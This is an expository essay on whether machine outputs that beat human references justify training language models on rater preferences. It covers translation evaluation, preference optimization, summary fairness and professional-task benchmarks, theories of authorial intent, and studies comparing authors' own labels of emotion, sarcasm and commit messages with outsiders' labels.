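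The two middle columns are the most useful, because only the raters differ between them. Crowdworkers ranked one of the Chinese-to-English human translations below five or more machine translations, while professionals ranked it above all of them. The crowdworkers hardly distinguished the ten translations, scoring them within 0.28 points of each other. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since the crowdworkers gave one rating per passage and the professionals gave three.

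Linguists produced the paraphrase by rewording an existing human translation as much as possible. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers favour literal translations, which are easier to check. That can't be the whole explanation, because WMT's own English-to-German raters, who ranked the paraphrase last, were researchers and translators. Requiring raters to mark errors probably matters too, since a rater who dislikes an unusual phrase has to identify what is wrong with it.

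Using MQM, the professionals gave the two ordinary human translations into German 0.75 and 0.91 error points per passage, while the best machine translation got 2.02. Incompetent or hurried raters could therefore explain much of the machines' apparent success in 2020.

They explain less of it now. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) tracked the rank of human references in later competitions where WMT's raters marked errors. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, no human reference came first in the three pairs rated this way. The references came 2nd of 15 for Japanese to Chinese, 8th of 15 for English to Spanish, and 6th and 9th of 19 for English to German. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators placed the human reference in the top group for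 only six of 15 pairs, on texts that the organizers had deliberately made harder.

Competent raters therefore prefer machine translations to many professional references. But the organizers chose subjects that annotators could judge without special expertise, so the result may not extend to subjects such as patents. It is again unclear how well the references show what translators can do, since Kim and colleagues found that between 19% and 87% of reference passages, depending on the language pair, contained at least one marked error. In 2026 many language pairs had no human reference, and WMT encouraged its translators to edit machine output instead of starting from scratch, so a win over a reference may no longer be a win over a person working alone.

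### When the human translation becomes the example to avoid

If machine translations are often better, designers can use them in training. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, proposed a method that treats the human reference as one candidate among three:

1. Take a source sentence and its human translation from FLORES-200, a multilingual collection of translated sentences.
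2. Have GPT-4 and ALMA, the model to be trained, translate it too.
3. Score all three translations with two reference-free metrics, models that estimate a translation's quality from the source and the translation alone, and average the two scores.
4. Label the highest-scoring translation as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected, and discard the third.
5. Train ALMA to make the preferred translation more probable and the rejected one less probable.

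The loss for each sentence x is

loss = −log σ( β · [log π(preferred | x) − log π(rejected | x)] ) − log π(preferred | x)

The first term resembles direct preference optimization but omits the comparison to the starting model π₀, which saves memory and time. The second term is ordinary imitation of the preferred translation. Suppose the metrics give GPT-4's translation 91, ALMA's 88 and the human's 84, so the human translation is the rejected one. If ALMA initially assigns it a log-probability of −15 and GPT-4's translation −20, the first term, with the researchers' β of 0.1, is −log σ(−0.5), or about 0.97. If training reverses the gap, so that ALMA is less likely to produce the human's translation than GPT-4's, the term falls to about 0.47.

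How often GPT-4's version beat the human reference depended on the translation direction and the metric. For translations into English, it won 79% of the time on one metric but only 54% on the other. For translations out of English, it won in no more than half of cases on either metric.

The results for translation into English have a further problem. The sentences in FLORES-200 came from English-language Wikimedia sites, and translators produced the versions in other languages. When a model translates a FLORES sentence from Chinese into English, the "reference" is therefore the original author's sentence, and the Chinese is the translation. Xu and colleagues give "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years" as an example of a flawed reference. They prefer GPT-4's version, which spells out the abbreviation and has Martelly being selected for Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council for the fifth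 time. But Michel Martelly was Haiti's president, and in the original news report he had just sworn in a new council, his fifth. The Chinese translator seems to have misread the sentence, and GPT-4 translated the misreading faithfully. The original author's sentence was correct and looked wrong only because the comparison treated the Chinese as the source.

The trained model improved on the metrics. On translations out of English from WMT's tests, its score on one metric rose from 82.7 to 85.7, above GPT-4 (83.8) and the human references (83.5). The researchers had used largely the same metrics to choose the training examples, so they checked for circularity. Training on examples chosen with either metric alone also raised scores on the others, and four bilingual raters gave the new model's Chinese-to-English translations 5.16 out of 6, against 4.86 for the original ALMA. This is decent evidence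 that the method improved ALMA, but it doesn't show that people prefer the new translations to the human references, because the raters never compared the two.

*Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues, 2024) later tested the method with the same data and starting model. It confirmed that the method raised the metric used in training by more than imitating the preferred translations did. For translations out of English, however, the method lowered chrF, which measures overlap with the human reference in short character sequences, from 49.5 to 47.7, while imitation raised it to 50.3. Removing the human references from the three candidates raised the method's chrF to 50.7 but lowered the training metric by about 0.3 points.

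A model that learns to reject human translations will produce fewer of their phrases, so the lower chrF doesn't prove that its translations got worse. The study used only automatic metrics, so it can't settle whether they did. The researchers also tried always making the human reference the preferred translation. This lowered every score below the untrained model's, including overlap with the references themselves. Training the model only to imitate the references did far less harm and improved most scores. The damage thus came from the way the method contrasts texts from different sources, not from the human translations.

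Whether a model's translation beats a human one also depends on the criterion. To reduce omissions and invented content, Wu, Nagata and colleagues (2024), in *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation*, selected the translation in which a program could match the largest share of source words. Most of the preferred translations came from ChatGPT, and many human ones became rejected examples. The approach seemed to reduce omissions and inventions, but results for overall quality were mixed. Freitag and colleagues had found that human translators add material more often than machines do, perhaps for fluency. A word-matching program may well penalize a translator's deliberate departures from the source.

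Automatic metrics can also misjudge the best systems. Kocmi and colleagues report that one system in the 2025 competition came first on automatic scores in all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human raters. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes using three reference-free metrics to help choose machine translations as substitutes for missing human references in the 2026 competition. The substitutes matched the strongest competitors in human evaluation when the procedure kept a translation from one of the most capable models, but scored up to 17 points lower when it didn't. A designer who rejects human references because of metric scores is relying on measurements that can still be wrong by this much.

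### What an average can hide

A win rate doesn't show where the losses are. Suppose 85% of posts ask for advice, and a model wins 80% of the time on those but only 20% of the time on the rest. Its overall win rate is 71%, which looks excellent, but a designer who trained it on all the posts would make the summaries of the other 15% worse.

Freitag and colleagues found a pattern like this in English-to-German translation. The human translators' error scores varied little from document to document. The machine systems scored almost as well as the humans on some documents and much worse on others, and the systems mostly did badly on the same ones.

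People can also lose out when a summary omits their views. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, studied summaries that combined eight customer reviews of a product or business. They estimated how much of each summary came from each group of reviewers, such as those who gave one star, and called a summary unfair if any group's share of it was less than 80% of that group's share of the original text. If negative reviews made up half of the text, for example, they had to account for at least 40% of the summary.

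By a word-matching estimate, 95% of human-written summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair, compared with 68% of GPT-3.5's. For Yelp reviews, it was 68% and 21%. By a second estimate, GPT-3.5's summaries were also unfair less often, but by a third they were unfair more often than the human ones, at 93% to 92% on Amazon and 64% to 56% on Yelp. More than half of the human summaries were unfair by every estimate, so returning to human references wouldn't necessarily protect minority opinions. GPT-3.5 is old, and these results don't show how current models treat those opinions. A designer would have to measure fairness separately, because a preference for one summary over another doesn't show whose reviews the preferred one omits.

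### Paid professional work

*GDPval* (2025) compares models with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI's researchers asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to create tasks from their own work and produce the deliverables. Other professionals from the same occupation compared these with the models' versions without knowing which was which. When OpenAI released the benchmark in September 2025, the best model won or tied in just under half of comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2.

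The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, compares AI agents' work on real freelance projects with the work of a paid freelancer. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. When the index appeared, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

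These references are much better evidence of what a creator can do than a Reddit TL;DR. GDPval's judges also know the kind of work they are judging. But both figures count ties as successes, so neither is a strict win rate, and on the Remote Labor Index the freelancer's work is still better in most projects. Both benchmarks use third-party judges. On the Remote Labor Index, they imagine a client's standards, but the actual client, who might know that a technically weaker design suits the company better, doesn't judge the work.

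### What does follow

Even if a model beats careful references on every kind of text, as judged by competent raters who share the writers' aim, that does not by itself show that rater preference is the better target. The raters have compared only particular outputs, and training on their choices will push the model towards outputs that nobody has compared yet. The strange summaries full of "stubbornly postponees" came from optimizing too hard against a model of raters' choices.

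Another, simpler response to a win is to train the model to imitate better examples. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained ALMA to reproduce GPT-4's translations into English, it scored 89.8 on the metric of interest, almost the same as the 90.0 it reached with contrastive preference optimization. For translation out of English, imitating GPT-4 barely helped. So for some tasks, the problem with imitation may mostly be the choice of examples, though someone still has to judge which examples are better.

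A win does show that imitating those particular references limits quality as the raters judge it. A model that imitated them perfectly would produce the same texts with the same frequencies. Anyone comparing its output with a reference would be comparing two random draws from the same distribution, so the model would win half the time on average, counting a tie as half a win. If another model reliably wins 70% of the time, it produces outputs these raters like more than what perfect imitation would usually give them.

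Xu and colleagues put this more strongly, writing that imitation "inherently caps model performance at the quality level of the training data". Their own results suggest that a model can slightly exceed that level. ALMA had learned to translate partly by imitating human translations, yet before any preference training it scored 81.5 on one metric for WMT's into-English tests, compared with 80.1 for the human references. It had also trained on a great deal of other text, and a model that learns from many translators need not repeat each one's mistakes. A model trained to imitate can therefore do better than its references by departing from them, but the training objective penalizes those departures.

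## What creator intent means and why it might carry authority

Even if designers stopped training models to imitate creators' texts, they would still have to decide how much creators' intentions should count. Mara meant something by her email, and a summary written by a person or a model can get her meaning right or wrong. But "what Mara intended" can refer to at least three things, and a summary can reflect one but not the others.

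### Meaning, purpose and kind of text

Semantic intent is what the creator meant to say. Mara meant, among other things, that the pumps will arrive on 15 June. Purposive intent is what the creator wanted the text to bring about, and Mara wanted Tom to hire somebody. Categorial intent is the kind of text the creator thought they were writing. Mara thought she was writing an ordinary update to her manager, and would be alarmed if Tom forwarded it to personnel as a formal complaint.

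Livingston's *Arguing over Intentions* explains Jerrold Levinson's distinction between semantic intentions, which concern what a text means, and categorial intentions, which concern what kind of text it is. Readers need a rough idea of the kind before they can work out the meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation* describes a text that could be a grocery list or an experimental story. Read as a grocery list, it means nothing beyond the items on it. Similarly, the Reddit post "Emma music gud yes very love magic" is a poor summary if the poster was trying to summarize, and a decent joke if they were joking.

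All three summaries of Mara's email are accurate, but only A serves her purpose. A summary can also keep every fact but misrepresent what kind of text the original is. OpenAI's researchers added "What should I do?" to embarrassing stories, which kept all the events but turned the anecdotes into requests for advice.

### Intent alignment concerns a different person

AI researchers also use the word "intent" in another sense. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H, the person it works for, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property intent alignment. When Tom asks his assistant for a summary, H is Tom, so an assistant that gives him B may be intent-aligned even though Mara would be annoyed. If Mara had asked the model to shorten her own draft, she would have been H, and both kinds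 of intent would have been hers.

Christiano defines alignment by what the system is trying to do, so an aligned system can still fail. In his example, an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned, because it was trying to get what the person wanted. Creator intent, used as a standard for outputs, concerns the result, which here is whether the summary conveys what Mara meant. An intent-aligned assistant could therefore misrepresent Mara, by mistake or because Tom wanted it to.

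The people who wrote the training text are even further from the operator's role. A poster whose TL;DR went into OpenAI's dataset does not operate the resulting model and may never use it. Under Christiano's definition, creators' intentions matter only as far as the operator cares about them, though operators often do. Tom, for example, would probably want to know that Mara is overworked, even if not in the next ten minutes.

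### What a speaker means

Much of the philosophical case for authors starts from Grice's *Meaning* (1957). Grice contrasts spots that mean measles with three rings on a bus bell that mean the bus is full. The spots don't mean measles if the patient doesn't have measles, but the rings still mean the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken and it isn't. This second kind of meaning seems to depend on somebody's intentions, and Grice tries to find out which ones.

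Grice concludes that to mean something by an utterance is, roughly, to intend it to affect an audience by means of the audience's recognizing that intention. Intending to make someone believe something is not enough. A person who leaves B's handkerchief at a murder scene wants the detective to suspect B, but doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief, since the plan works only if the detective fails to recognize the intention. Acting openly is not enough either. If someone shows Mr X a photograph of his wife being too familiar with another man, it makes him suspicious just as it would if he had come across it by accident, whereas a drawing of the same scene persuades him only if he realizes that somebody is trying to tell him something.

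This gives a test for separating meaning from purpose. Grice holds that only the "primary intention" counts towards meaning. If a speaker tells a man something to get him to act, the action the speaker hopes for is not part of what the speaker meant. So if Mara expected the bare fact of her two jobs to move Tom to hire somebody, the hiring was her purpose but not part of her meaning. But she may have been hinting, expecting Tom to see that she was asking for help and to act partly for that reason. In that case, the request was part of what she meant, and summaries B and C leave out some of her meaning as well as her purpose. A reader may not be able to tell from the email alone whether she was hinting.

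Grice thinks we can usually discover people's intentions without difficulty. We presume that people mean what their words normally convey, and we use context to decide between possibilities. For example, someone who calls for a pump at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. What a person means can still differ from what their sentence means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* credits Grice with making that distinction basic. The dispute about literature is largely over whether a finished text means what its author meant or what its sentences mean.

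### The case against the author

The critic William Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley argued in *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946, reprinted 1954) that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a literary work's success. They asked how a critic can find out what a poet was trying to do. If the poet succeeded, the poem shows it, but if the poet failed, the critic has to look outside the poem for an intention that isn't in it.

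Wimsatt and Beardsley apply this to a line by T. S. Eliot about mermaids singing, which resembles a line by John Donne. A critic could have written to Eliot, who was then alive, to ask whether he had Donne in mind. They argue that his answer would have nothing to do with the poem, because critics do not settle questions "by consulting the oracle". They think the critic should ask instead whether the line makes better sense as an allusion.

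Barthes goes further in *The Death of the Author* and denies that a text has a single meaning for critics to decipher. He describes a text as a tissue of quotations from many sources, whose unity lies in "its destination", the reader.

Neither essay gives a designer much reason to ignore Mara. Wimsatt and Beardsley exempt practical messages, which succeed "if and only if we correctly infer the intention". Barthes is writing about texts that people write for their own sake and "no longer in order to act directly upon reality", but Mara wanted to act on reality. Barthes also gives no support to paid raters, because the reader in his essay is "without history, without biography, without psychology", and any rater a company hires has all three.

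The exemption for practical messages doesn't cover everything a language model processes. People ask models to translate poems and shorten stories, and many posts are part message and part performance. The dispute is still open for those texts.

### Hirsch and Carroll in defence of the author

The literary scholar E. D. Hirsch argued in 1967 that words alone don't fix a meaning. *Authors, Intentions and Literary Meaning* (Irvin, 2006) discusses Hirsch's example, "My car ran out of gas", which by the rules of English could mean that somebody's railway carriage dashed out of a cloud of argon. Irvin answers that linguistic conventions are richer than Hirsch allowed, since they include a default reading that holds unless the context overturns it.

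Irony is a better example for Hirsch's view. Daniel Defoe published a pamphlet that ironically called for harsh treatment of religious Dissenters, and many readers thought it was sincere. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the debate, Defoe's intention seems to be the only ground for calling it ironic. Beardsley replied that a text can't be ironic unless somebody could take it that way. That is fair, but a possible ironic reading doesn't show that the pamphlet is ironic.

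Hirsch also separated a text's meaning from its significance. Meaning is what someone willed to convey by the words. Significance, in a phrase that Public Discourse quotes, is "always 'meaning-to,' never 'meaning-in.'" The delivery date in Mara's email may be what matters most to Tom today, and he can treat it as the most important part without misreading her.

Hirsch softened his position, and Leschert (1992) reports that he widened "meaning" to cover whatever a text means to an interpreter, including readings that partly or wholly disregard the author's will. According to Gordon (1980), Hirsch held that no standard of interpretation follows from a text itself, so people have to choose one, and most choose the author's intention. The stricter view still has defenders. Holloway (2025) argues in *A Defense of “Extreme” Intentionalism* that authors' intentions are necessary and sufficient to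 fix what their works mean.

The philosopher Noël Carroll (1992) offers a more moderate version in *Art, Intention, and Conversation*. He observes that when we hear somebody speak, we normally try to work out what they intend to say, and he proposes treating artworks the same way. The author's intention then determines which of the text's possible meanings it has, but can't add new ones. Critics object that a novel is more like a monologue than a conversation. Even if this objection holds for novels, it doesn't apply to Mara's email, which is part of an actual conversation.

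Moderate intentionalists require an author's intention to mesh with the text, so that a fair amount of what the author wrote fits it. It isn't enough that the text doesn't contradict the intention. If Agatha Christie had announced that her detective Hercule Poirot was a Martian in disguise, nothing in the books would have contradicted her.

### An informed outsider who need not like the text

Levinson's position, hypothetical intentionalism, lies between these camps. It holds that a work means what an appropriate, well-informed audience would most reasonably take its author to have intended. This audience knows the language, the period, and the author's other works and public persona. It doesn't use private diaries or, as Livingston notes, what the author said in interviews about the intended meaning. For categorial intent, though, Levinson goes by what the author actually intended.

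Carroll asks why anyone should keep a hypothesis about an author's intention after a diary has shown it to be false. Levinson replies that the diary shows what the person meant, while the audience's best hypothesis determines what the work means. Irvin quotes Levinson's distinction between what "Kafka the writer" communicates and what "Kafka the person" might oddly have had in mind.

The outsider's important role in this theory is to work out what somebody else meant. A member of the ideal audience could find Mara's email tedious and her hint irritating and still be right about what she meant by both. In David Hume's theory of taste, by contrast, the ideal judges' approval sets the standard. A rater who asks what Mara was trying to say, rather than picking the summary that reads best, is doing something like Levinson's exercise.

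Levinson gives liking a role only when the evidence supports two readings equally. The audience may then choose the one that makes the work artistically better. The philosopher Stephen Davies objects that artistic value matters much earlier, because an audience will assume that the artist was aiming at the best work the text can support. Levinson's defenders answer that artists can try to make excellent work without having intended the best available reading. The tie-breaker wouldn't suit Mara's email, because if two readings of a delivery date are equally likely, Tom should ask her which one she meant.

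William Tolhurst's earlier version of the theory uses the audience the author had in mind. Philosophers worried that this audience might be a tiny group with private knowledge, which would make the meaning of a published work private. In Mara's case, such knowledge is an advantage, because her intended audience is one man who knows which colleague left in March and what she did. A contractor who reads the email without that knowledge is a poor substitute for him.

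### An argument for creator authority

Hirsch's concession that people must choose a standard means that anyone who chooses the creator's intention needs reasons. Three are available:

1. Creators know best what they meant.
2. A summary, translation or edit of a text speaks in its creator's name.
3. Other people should not replace the creator's purpose with their own.

A model that works from a creator's text should be faithful to what the creator intended, and the creator should be the final authority on that intent.

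The claim that creators know best requires only that they be more reliable than the alternatives, not that they be infallible. Whether they are more reliable is an empirical question, and experiments in which outsiders misread writers' states of mind bear on it. Wimsatt and Beardsley can cite Socrates against the claim. He asked poets what some of their own most elaborate passages meant, and reported that almost anyone present could have talked about the poems better than the poets did. But explaining a poem well is a different skill from knowing which date you meant.

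The claim that the output speaks in the creator's name conflicts with Wimsatt and Beardsley's view that a poem is "detached from the author at birth" and belongs to the public. Patterson (1990), in *Intention*, compares the position they rejected, that authors own or answer for their meaning, to "a kind of intellectual copyright". But public ownership of an author's words doesn't give anyone permission to attribute new words to the author. When OpenAI's model wrote "I'm a bit nervous and excited" for the man with the beach date, it attributed a state of mind to a living person, who can reasonably complain if it is the wrong one.

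This reply is strongest for first-person summaries and translations, which readers treat as the author's own words. It is weaker for a note to Tom that begins "Mara says", and weaker still for one that just gives the date. It doesn't cover the use of a text as a training example. A model trained on 100,000 TL;DRs does not write on behalf of the people who wrote them, so any claim they may have on what it writes for somebody else needs a different argument.

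The premise about purpose is the most doubtful. Readers have their own purposes, and there is nothing wrong with Tom's wanting only the date. Irvin describes a pluralist view, held by Robert Stecker, on which interpretation can legitimately aim at the author's meaning, at what careful readers find in a work, or at other things. A defender of creators can narrow the premise to say that Tom may set Mara's purpose aside, but nobody should misrepresent it to him. Even readers who use a text against its author's wishes need to understand what the author meant to do it well. In a comparable example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a critic who reads a Jules Verne novel against the grain to expose its racist attitudes must first be sure that Verne was not being ironic.

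With that change, the argument supports a duty not to misrepresent creators. It doesn't support a duty to help them get what they want.

### Four awkward creators

Suppose Mara had typed 15 July when she meant 15 June. If her intention alone fixes the meaning, the email means 15 June. Irvin objects that on such a theory nobody can ever misspeak, and an author who writes "cauliflower" for broccoli has used "cauliflower" to mean broccoli. Irvin compares meaning something to pole vaulting, where the vaulter can knock the bar off even though everyone can see what they are trying to do. On Carroll's view, the slip leaves the email meaning 15 July. Levinson's informed reader would notice that elsewhere in the email Mara calls a shipment due on 1 June two weeks late, and conclude that she meant 15 June. A good summary would do the same and mention the discrepancy. Mara has complete authority to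 correct the date, but insisting that the original email was clear wouldn't make it clear.

An author can also misremember what they meant. Half a year later, after a quarrel with Tom, Mara may sincerely recall the email as a direct request for help. Grice noticed that when philosophers are asked to explain an unclear passage in their own work, the answer is sometimes "more like a decision" than a memory. Mara's account in December might be a decision too, and the email and what she told friends in June could be better evidence of what she meant. So the premise that creators know best is safest soon after they write. For Grice, even a plan the author announced beforehand is not conclusive, since a speaker who says they will use a word in an unusual way can slip back into the ordinary one.

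Other authors want to mislead. Suppose a van's only owner has been a driving school, and the seller advertises it as having had one owner, hoping that the buyer won't ask who. The seller means that the van has had one owner, which is true. The hope that the buyer won't ask works only if the buyer doesn't recognize it, so by Grice's test it isn't part of the meaning, just as the planted handkerchief wasn't. An assistant that summarizes the advertisement for the buyer should report the single owner accurately. It has no reason to serve the seller's purpose, and it would do well to add that the advertisement doesn't say who the owner was. An assistant trained to respect purposive intent without exceptions would help the seller mislead the buyer.

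When a minister delivers a speech that an aide wrote, the creator and the speaker are different people. The aide knows best what the sentences were supposed to mean, but the speech is in the minister's name. If the aide slipped in a private joke that the minister never noticed, the aide intended the joke but the minister didn't. Irvin describes a version of hypothetical intentionalism that suits this case. Careful readers attribute the text to a postulated author, who resembles the real one but has full command of the language and knows everything the words could allude to. An audience does something similar when it treats the speech as the work of one competent politician. The minister should have the final say on what the speech means when it is translated or summarized, because the minister adopted the words and is answerable for them. The same seems right when a model drafts the speech,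 since it is doubtful that the model has an intention to consult.

### Who decides whether it is any good

In these cases, authority over meaning stays fairly close to the creator or to whoever adopts the text. Authority over quality would need a further argument, and Carroll comes closest to supplying one. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *On Criticism* attributes to him the thesis that a work's value lies exclusively in the artist's success in achieving their intention. If that were true of emails and summaries, knowing the creator's intention would be a large part of judging their quality. The reviewer objects that audiences sometimes get more out of a work than its artist specifically intended. Wimsatt and Beardsley object that a skilful murder also goes according to plan, so a critic needs to ask more than whether the plan succeeded to distinguish a murder from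 a poem.

Even if Carroll is right about value, that doesn't make creators the judges of it. Wimsatt and Beardsley quote three questions that Goethe thought a critic should ask: what the author set out to do, whether the plan was reasonable, and how far the author succeeded. Mara is the best authority on what she set out to do. Someone who knows the firm's budget can better judge whether it was reasonable to hint at a new hire in an email about pumps. Whether the hint worked depends on what Tom understood and did, which Mara can learn only by observing him.

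Although Hirsch was loyal to authors, he also wanted to keep describing a text's meaning separate from evaluating the text. In *Objective Interpretation*, he complains that critics had come to treat the two as inseparable. A designer can apply the same separation to a creator's feedback. If Mara rejects a summary because she never said what it claims, that should normally rule it out. If she rejects B because she would rather Tom read about her workload, she has told the designer something true about her purpose, but B may still be the better summary for Tom, who has ten minutes before a phone call.

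## What creators know that raters cannot see

The argument for creator authority starts from the claim that creators know best what they meant. Researchers can test part of that claim by having people label their own writing and comparing those labels with the ones outsiders give the same texts.

### Emotions

To study emotion in text, Li and colleagues recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who uploaded 729 of their own posts from the past year and ticked every emotion they thought each post expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people then tried to identify the emotions the author had expressed. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task.

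The researchers took a majority vote among the people and another among the models. They compared each with the authors' labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If an author and a rater each tick "joy" on a random 20% of posts, they will agree on 68% of them (4% where both tick it and 64% where neither does). If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5. In the study, kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion and on who was labelling.

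On most emotions, the models came closer to the authors' labels than people did. The exceptions were grief, sadness and curiosity, where people similar to the author did about as well or better. On average across emotions, the models found 50% of the labels authors had chosen, compared with 29% for similar people and 24% for dissimilar ones. But only 38% of the labels the models chose matched the author's, the same as for similar people. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made very little difference.

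Some posts contained too little information for outsiders to identify the author's emotions. One author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and ticked love, excitement and optimism. A stranger might guess the first two, but optimism is harder to infer. Many of the misread posts came from Reddit discussions, which the outsiders saw without the rest of the conversation. In other cases, authors ticked "neutral" for posts with clearly emotional language.

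Outsiders probably misunderstood less than the gap suggests. The 28 labels overlap, so a person who ticks "joy" when the author ticked "excitement" is counted as wrong but hasn't missed much. The researchers also suspected that some authors had labelled carelessly, but kept those labels because outsiders can't check them. An author who labelled the same post again a month later might not choose exactly the same labels.

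### Sarcasm

Sarcasm is a cleaner test because the author either meant it or didn't. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, asked Twitter users for one sarcastic tweet and three non-sarcastic ones that they had already posted. The users had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it plainly, and a linguist threw out tweets with unclear explanations. Three outsiders then labelled each of 459 tweets, and the majority decided:

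| | Outsiders: sarcastic | Outsiders: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author did not | 50 | 322 |

The third-party raters missed 30% of the sarcastic tweets, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were sincere. They agreed with the tweet's author 83% of the time, but someone who never labelled a tweet sarcastic would have agreed 81% of the time.

In one of the tweets, the author thanked somebody for being "so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings". The explanation was that a writer had berated the author at a book signing while arguing over whether they were really flying to Singapore straight afterwards. A stranger who reads only the tweet has little reason to doubt that the thanks were sincere.

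Oprea and Magdy also checked an older dataset, whose builders had removed tags such as #sarcasm before showing tweets to annotators. The annotators had labelled 58% of the tagged tweets non-sarcastic. Some of those tags probably named a topic, as in a complaint about sarcasm, but many must have stated the author's intent. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) reports a similar mismatch and suggests that tags and annotators capture different things.

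The gap between what creators know and what raters can see affects what a model can learn. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, described everyday situations to people and collected 7,040 replies. The writers rated how sarcastic their own replies were, and then outsiders rated the same replies. The two groups considered similar shares of the replies sarcastic (31% for writers and 34% for outsiders), but models trained and tested on the outsiders' labels did consistently better than models trained and tested on the writers' own.

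Outside raters base their labels on text that a model can also read, while a writer's label depends partly on something that isn't in the text. A reward model may therefore predict raters' choices accurately, and more easily than creators' choices, even if the raters' choices are no closer to what the creators meant. Jang and Frassinelli cite earlier work in which sarcasm detectors trained on outsiders' labels scored 0.75 out of 1 when tested on outsiders' labels and 0.33 when tested on authors' labels.

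### Why a programmer changed the code

The information raters lack is often an ordinary fact rather than a state of mind. Programmers who share a code base save their work in units called commits, each with a short note called a commit message. A commit's diff lists the lines added and removed, but it may not show the reason for the change, which the programmer usually knows.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models for Commit Message Generation*, collected eight messages for each of 366 commits: three from large language models, four from older systems and one from the developer. Two of the researchers picked the message that best fitted the diff, without knowing the source of each. They chose a language model's message 78% of the time and the developer's 13.1%. Having three messages per commit helped the language models, but ChatGPT's messages and the larger Llama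 2 model's were each chosen more than twice as often as the developers'.

In one commit, the developer gave a database setting the default value "default" and wrote "Fixing mongo storage provider name." ChatGPT wrote "Set default value for name in MongoDBStorageProvider." Both researchers preferred ChatGPT's message, and it does describe the diff better. The developer's message is vague, but a colleague could learn from "fixing" that something had been wrong. This didn't count in the comparison because the researchers were judging only how well each message fit the diff.

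Not every loss can be explained this way, because developers sometimes write poor messages. In *An Empirical Study on Commit Message Generation using LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined 200 model-written messages that had scored zero on every measure of overlap with the developer's message. They blamed a poor message from the developer in 36% of cases and the model's lack of context in 10.5%. One developer had corrected a web address in the Czech version of a program and written only "Update urls.js". The developer presumably knew what was wrong with the old address, but a reader can't learn that from the message.

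### Starting from the developer's message

If developers know things that they express badly, a model might do best by improving their messages. Li, Faragó and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Optimization is Better than Generation*. They first compared developers' messages for 381 commits from open-source Apache Software Foundation projects with messages that a GPT-4 system had written from scratch. In 46.5% of cases, they judged that the developer had drawn on context that the system missed, most often the goal of the change but sometimes a project rule or an earlier commit.

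Their new method starts with the developer's message and works as follows:

1. Programs collect up to seven kinds of context, such as summaries of the affected code and the titles of related bug reports.
2. GPT-4 rewrites the message several times, each time using one new piece of context.
3. Automatic evaluators score the versions, and the best one goes into the next round.
4. The process stops when the scores have nearly stopped improving.

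Two researchers ranked the messages for 76 commits, and 22 Apache developers ranked them for ten of those commits. Neither group knew who or what had written each message. The table shows how often the Apache developers ranked each message first, with ties possible. It leaves out a fourth candidate, a message that a model completed from the developer's opening words.

| Criterion | Improved message | GPT-4 from scratch | Developer's own |
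|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why | 65% | 20% | 9% |
| Covers what changed | 63% | 25% | 5% |
| Concise | 7% | 12% | 45% |
| Well written | 39% | 32% | 12% |

The researchers favoured the improved messages even more strongly, giving them 89% of first places for explaining why. But they too ranked the developer's own message first for conciseness more often than the improved one.

The new method scored much higher on "why" than GPT-4 did writing from scratch, which suggests that the developers' messages contained useful information that GPT-4 hadn't found. But the new method also had extra tools for collecting context and a search for the best version. The researchers tested it without the search and without some of the tools, but not without the developer's message, so it is unclear how much the message contributed.

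Most of the 22 developers must also have been judging changes that somebody else made. They could tell whether an explanation was logical, but not whether it was the real reason for the change. In the paper's main example, the improved message describes a deleted parameter as redundant because the class already stored the same value, which a careful reader can confirm from the code. The message also includes the claim that the change makes the code more readable and maintainable, which is true of almost any cleanup.

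In *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), six experienced developers with access to each project's full repository gave commit messages separate scores for explaining "what" changed and "why". Similarity to the original developer's message predicted these scores poorly. The best of six similarity measures had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the "what" scores and only 0.20 with the "why" scores, where 1 would be perfect. However, the researchers had deleted links to bug reports from the developers' messages before the rating, so a developer who had explained a change by linking to a bug report got no credit for it.

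### Adding the bug report

Developers call such reports issues. An issue can report a bug or request a feature, and it often gives the reason for a change. In *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information*, Ren, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave models the linked issue along with the diff. They tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each at two reasoning settings, on 1,061 commits. Adding the issue made the models' messages more similar to the developers' on all five automatic measures, by an average of 9% to 31%.

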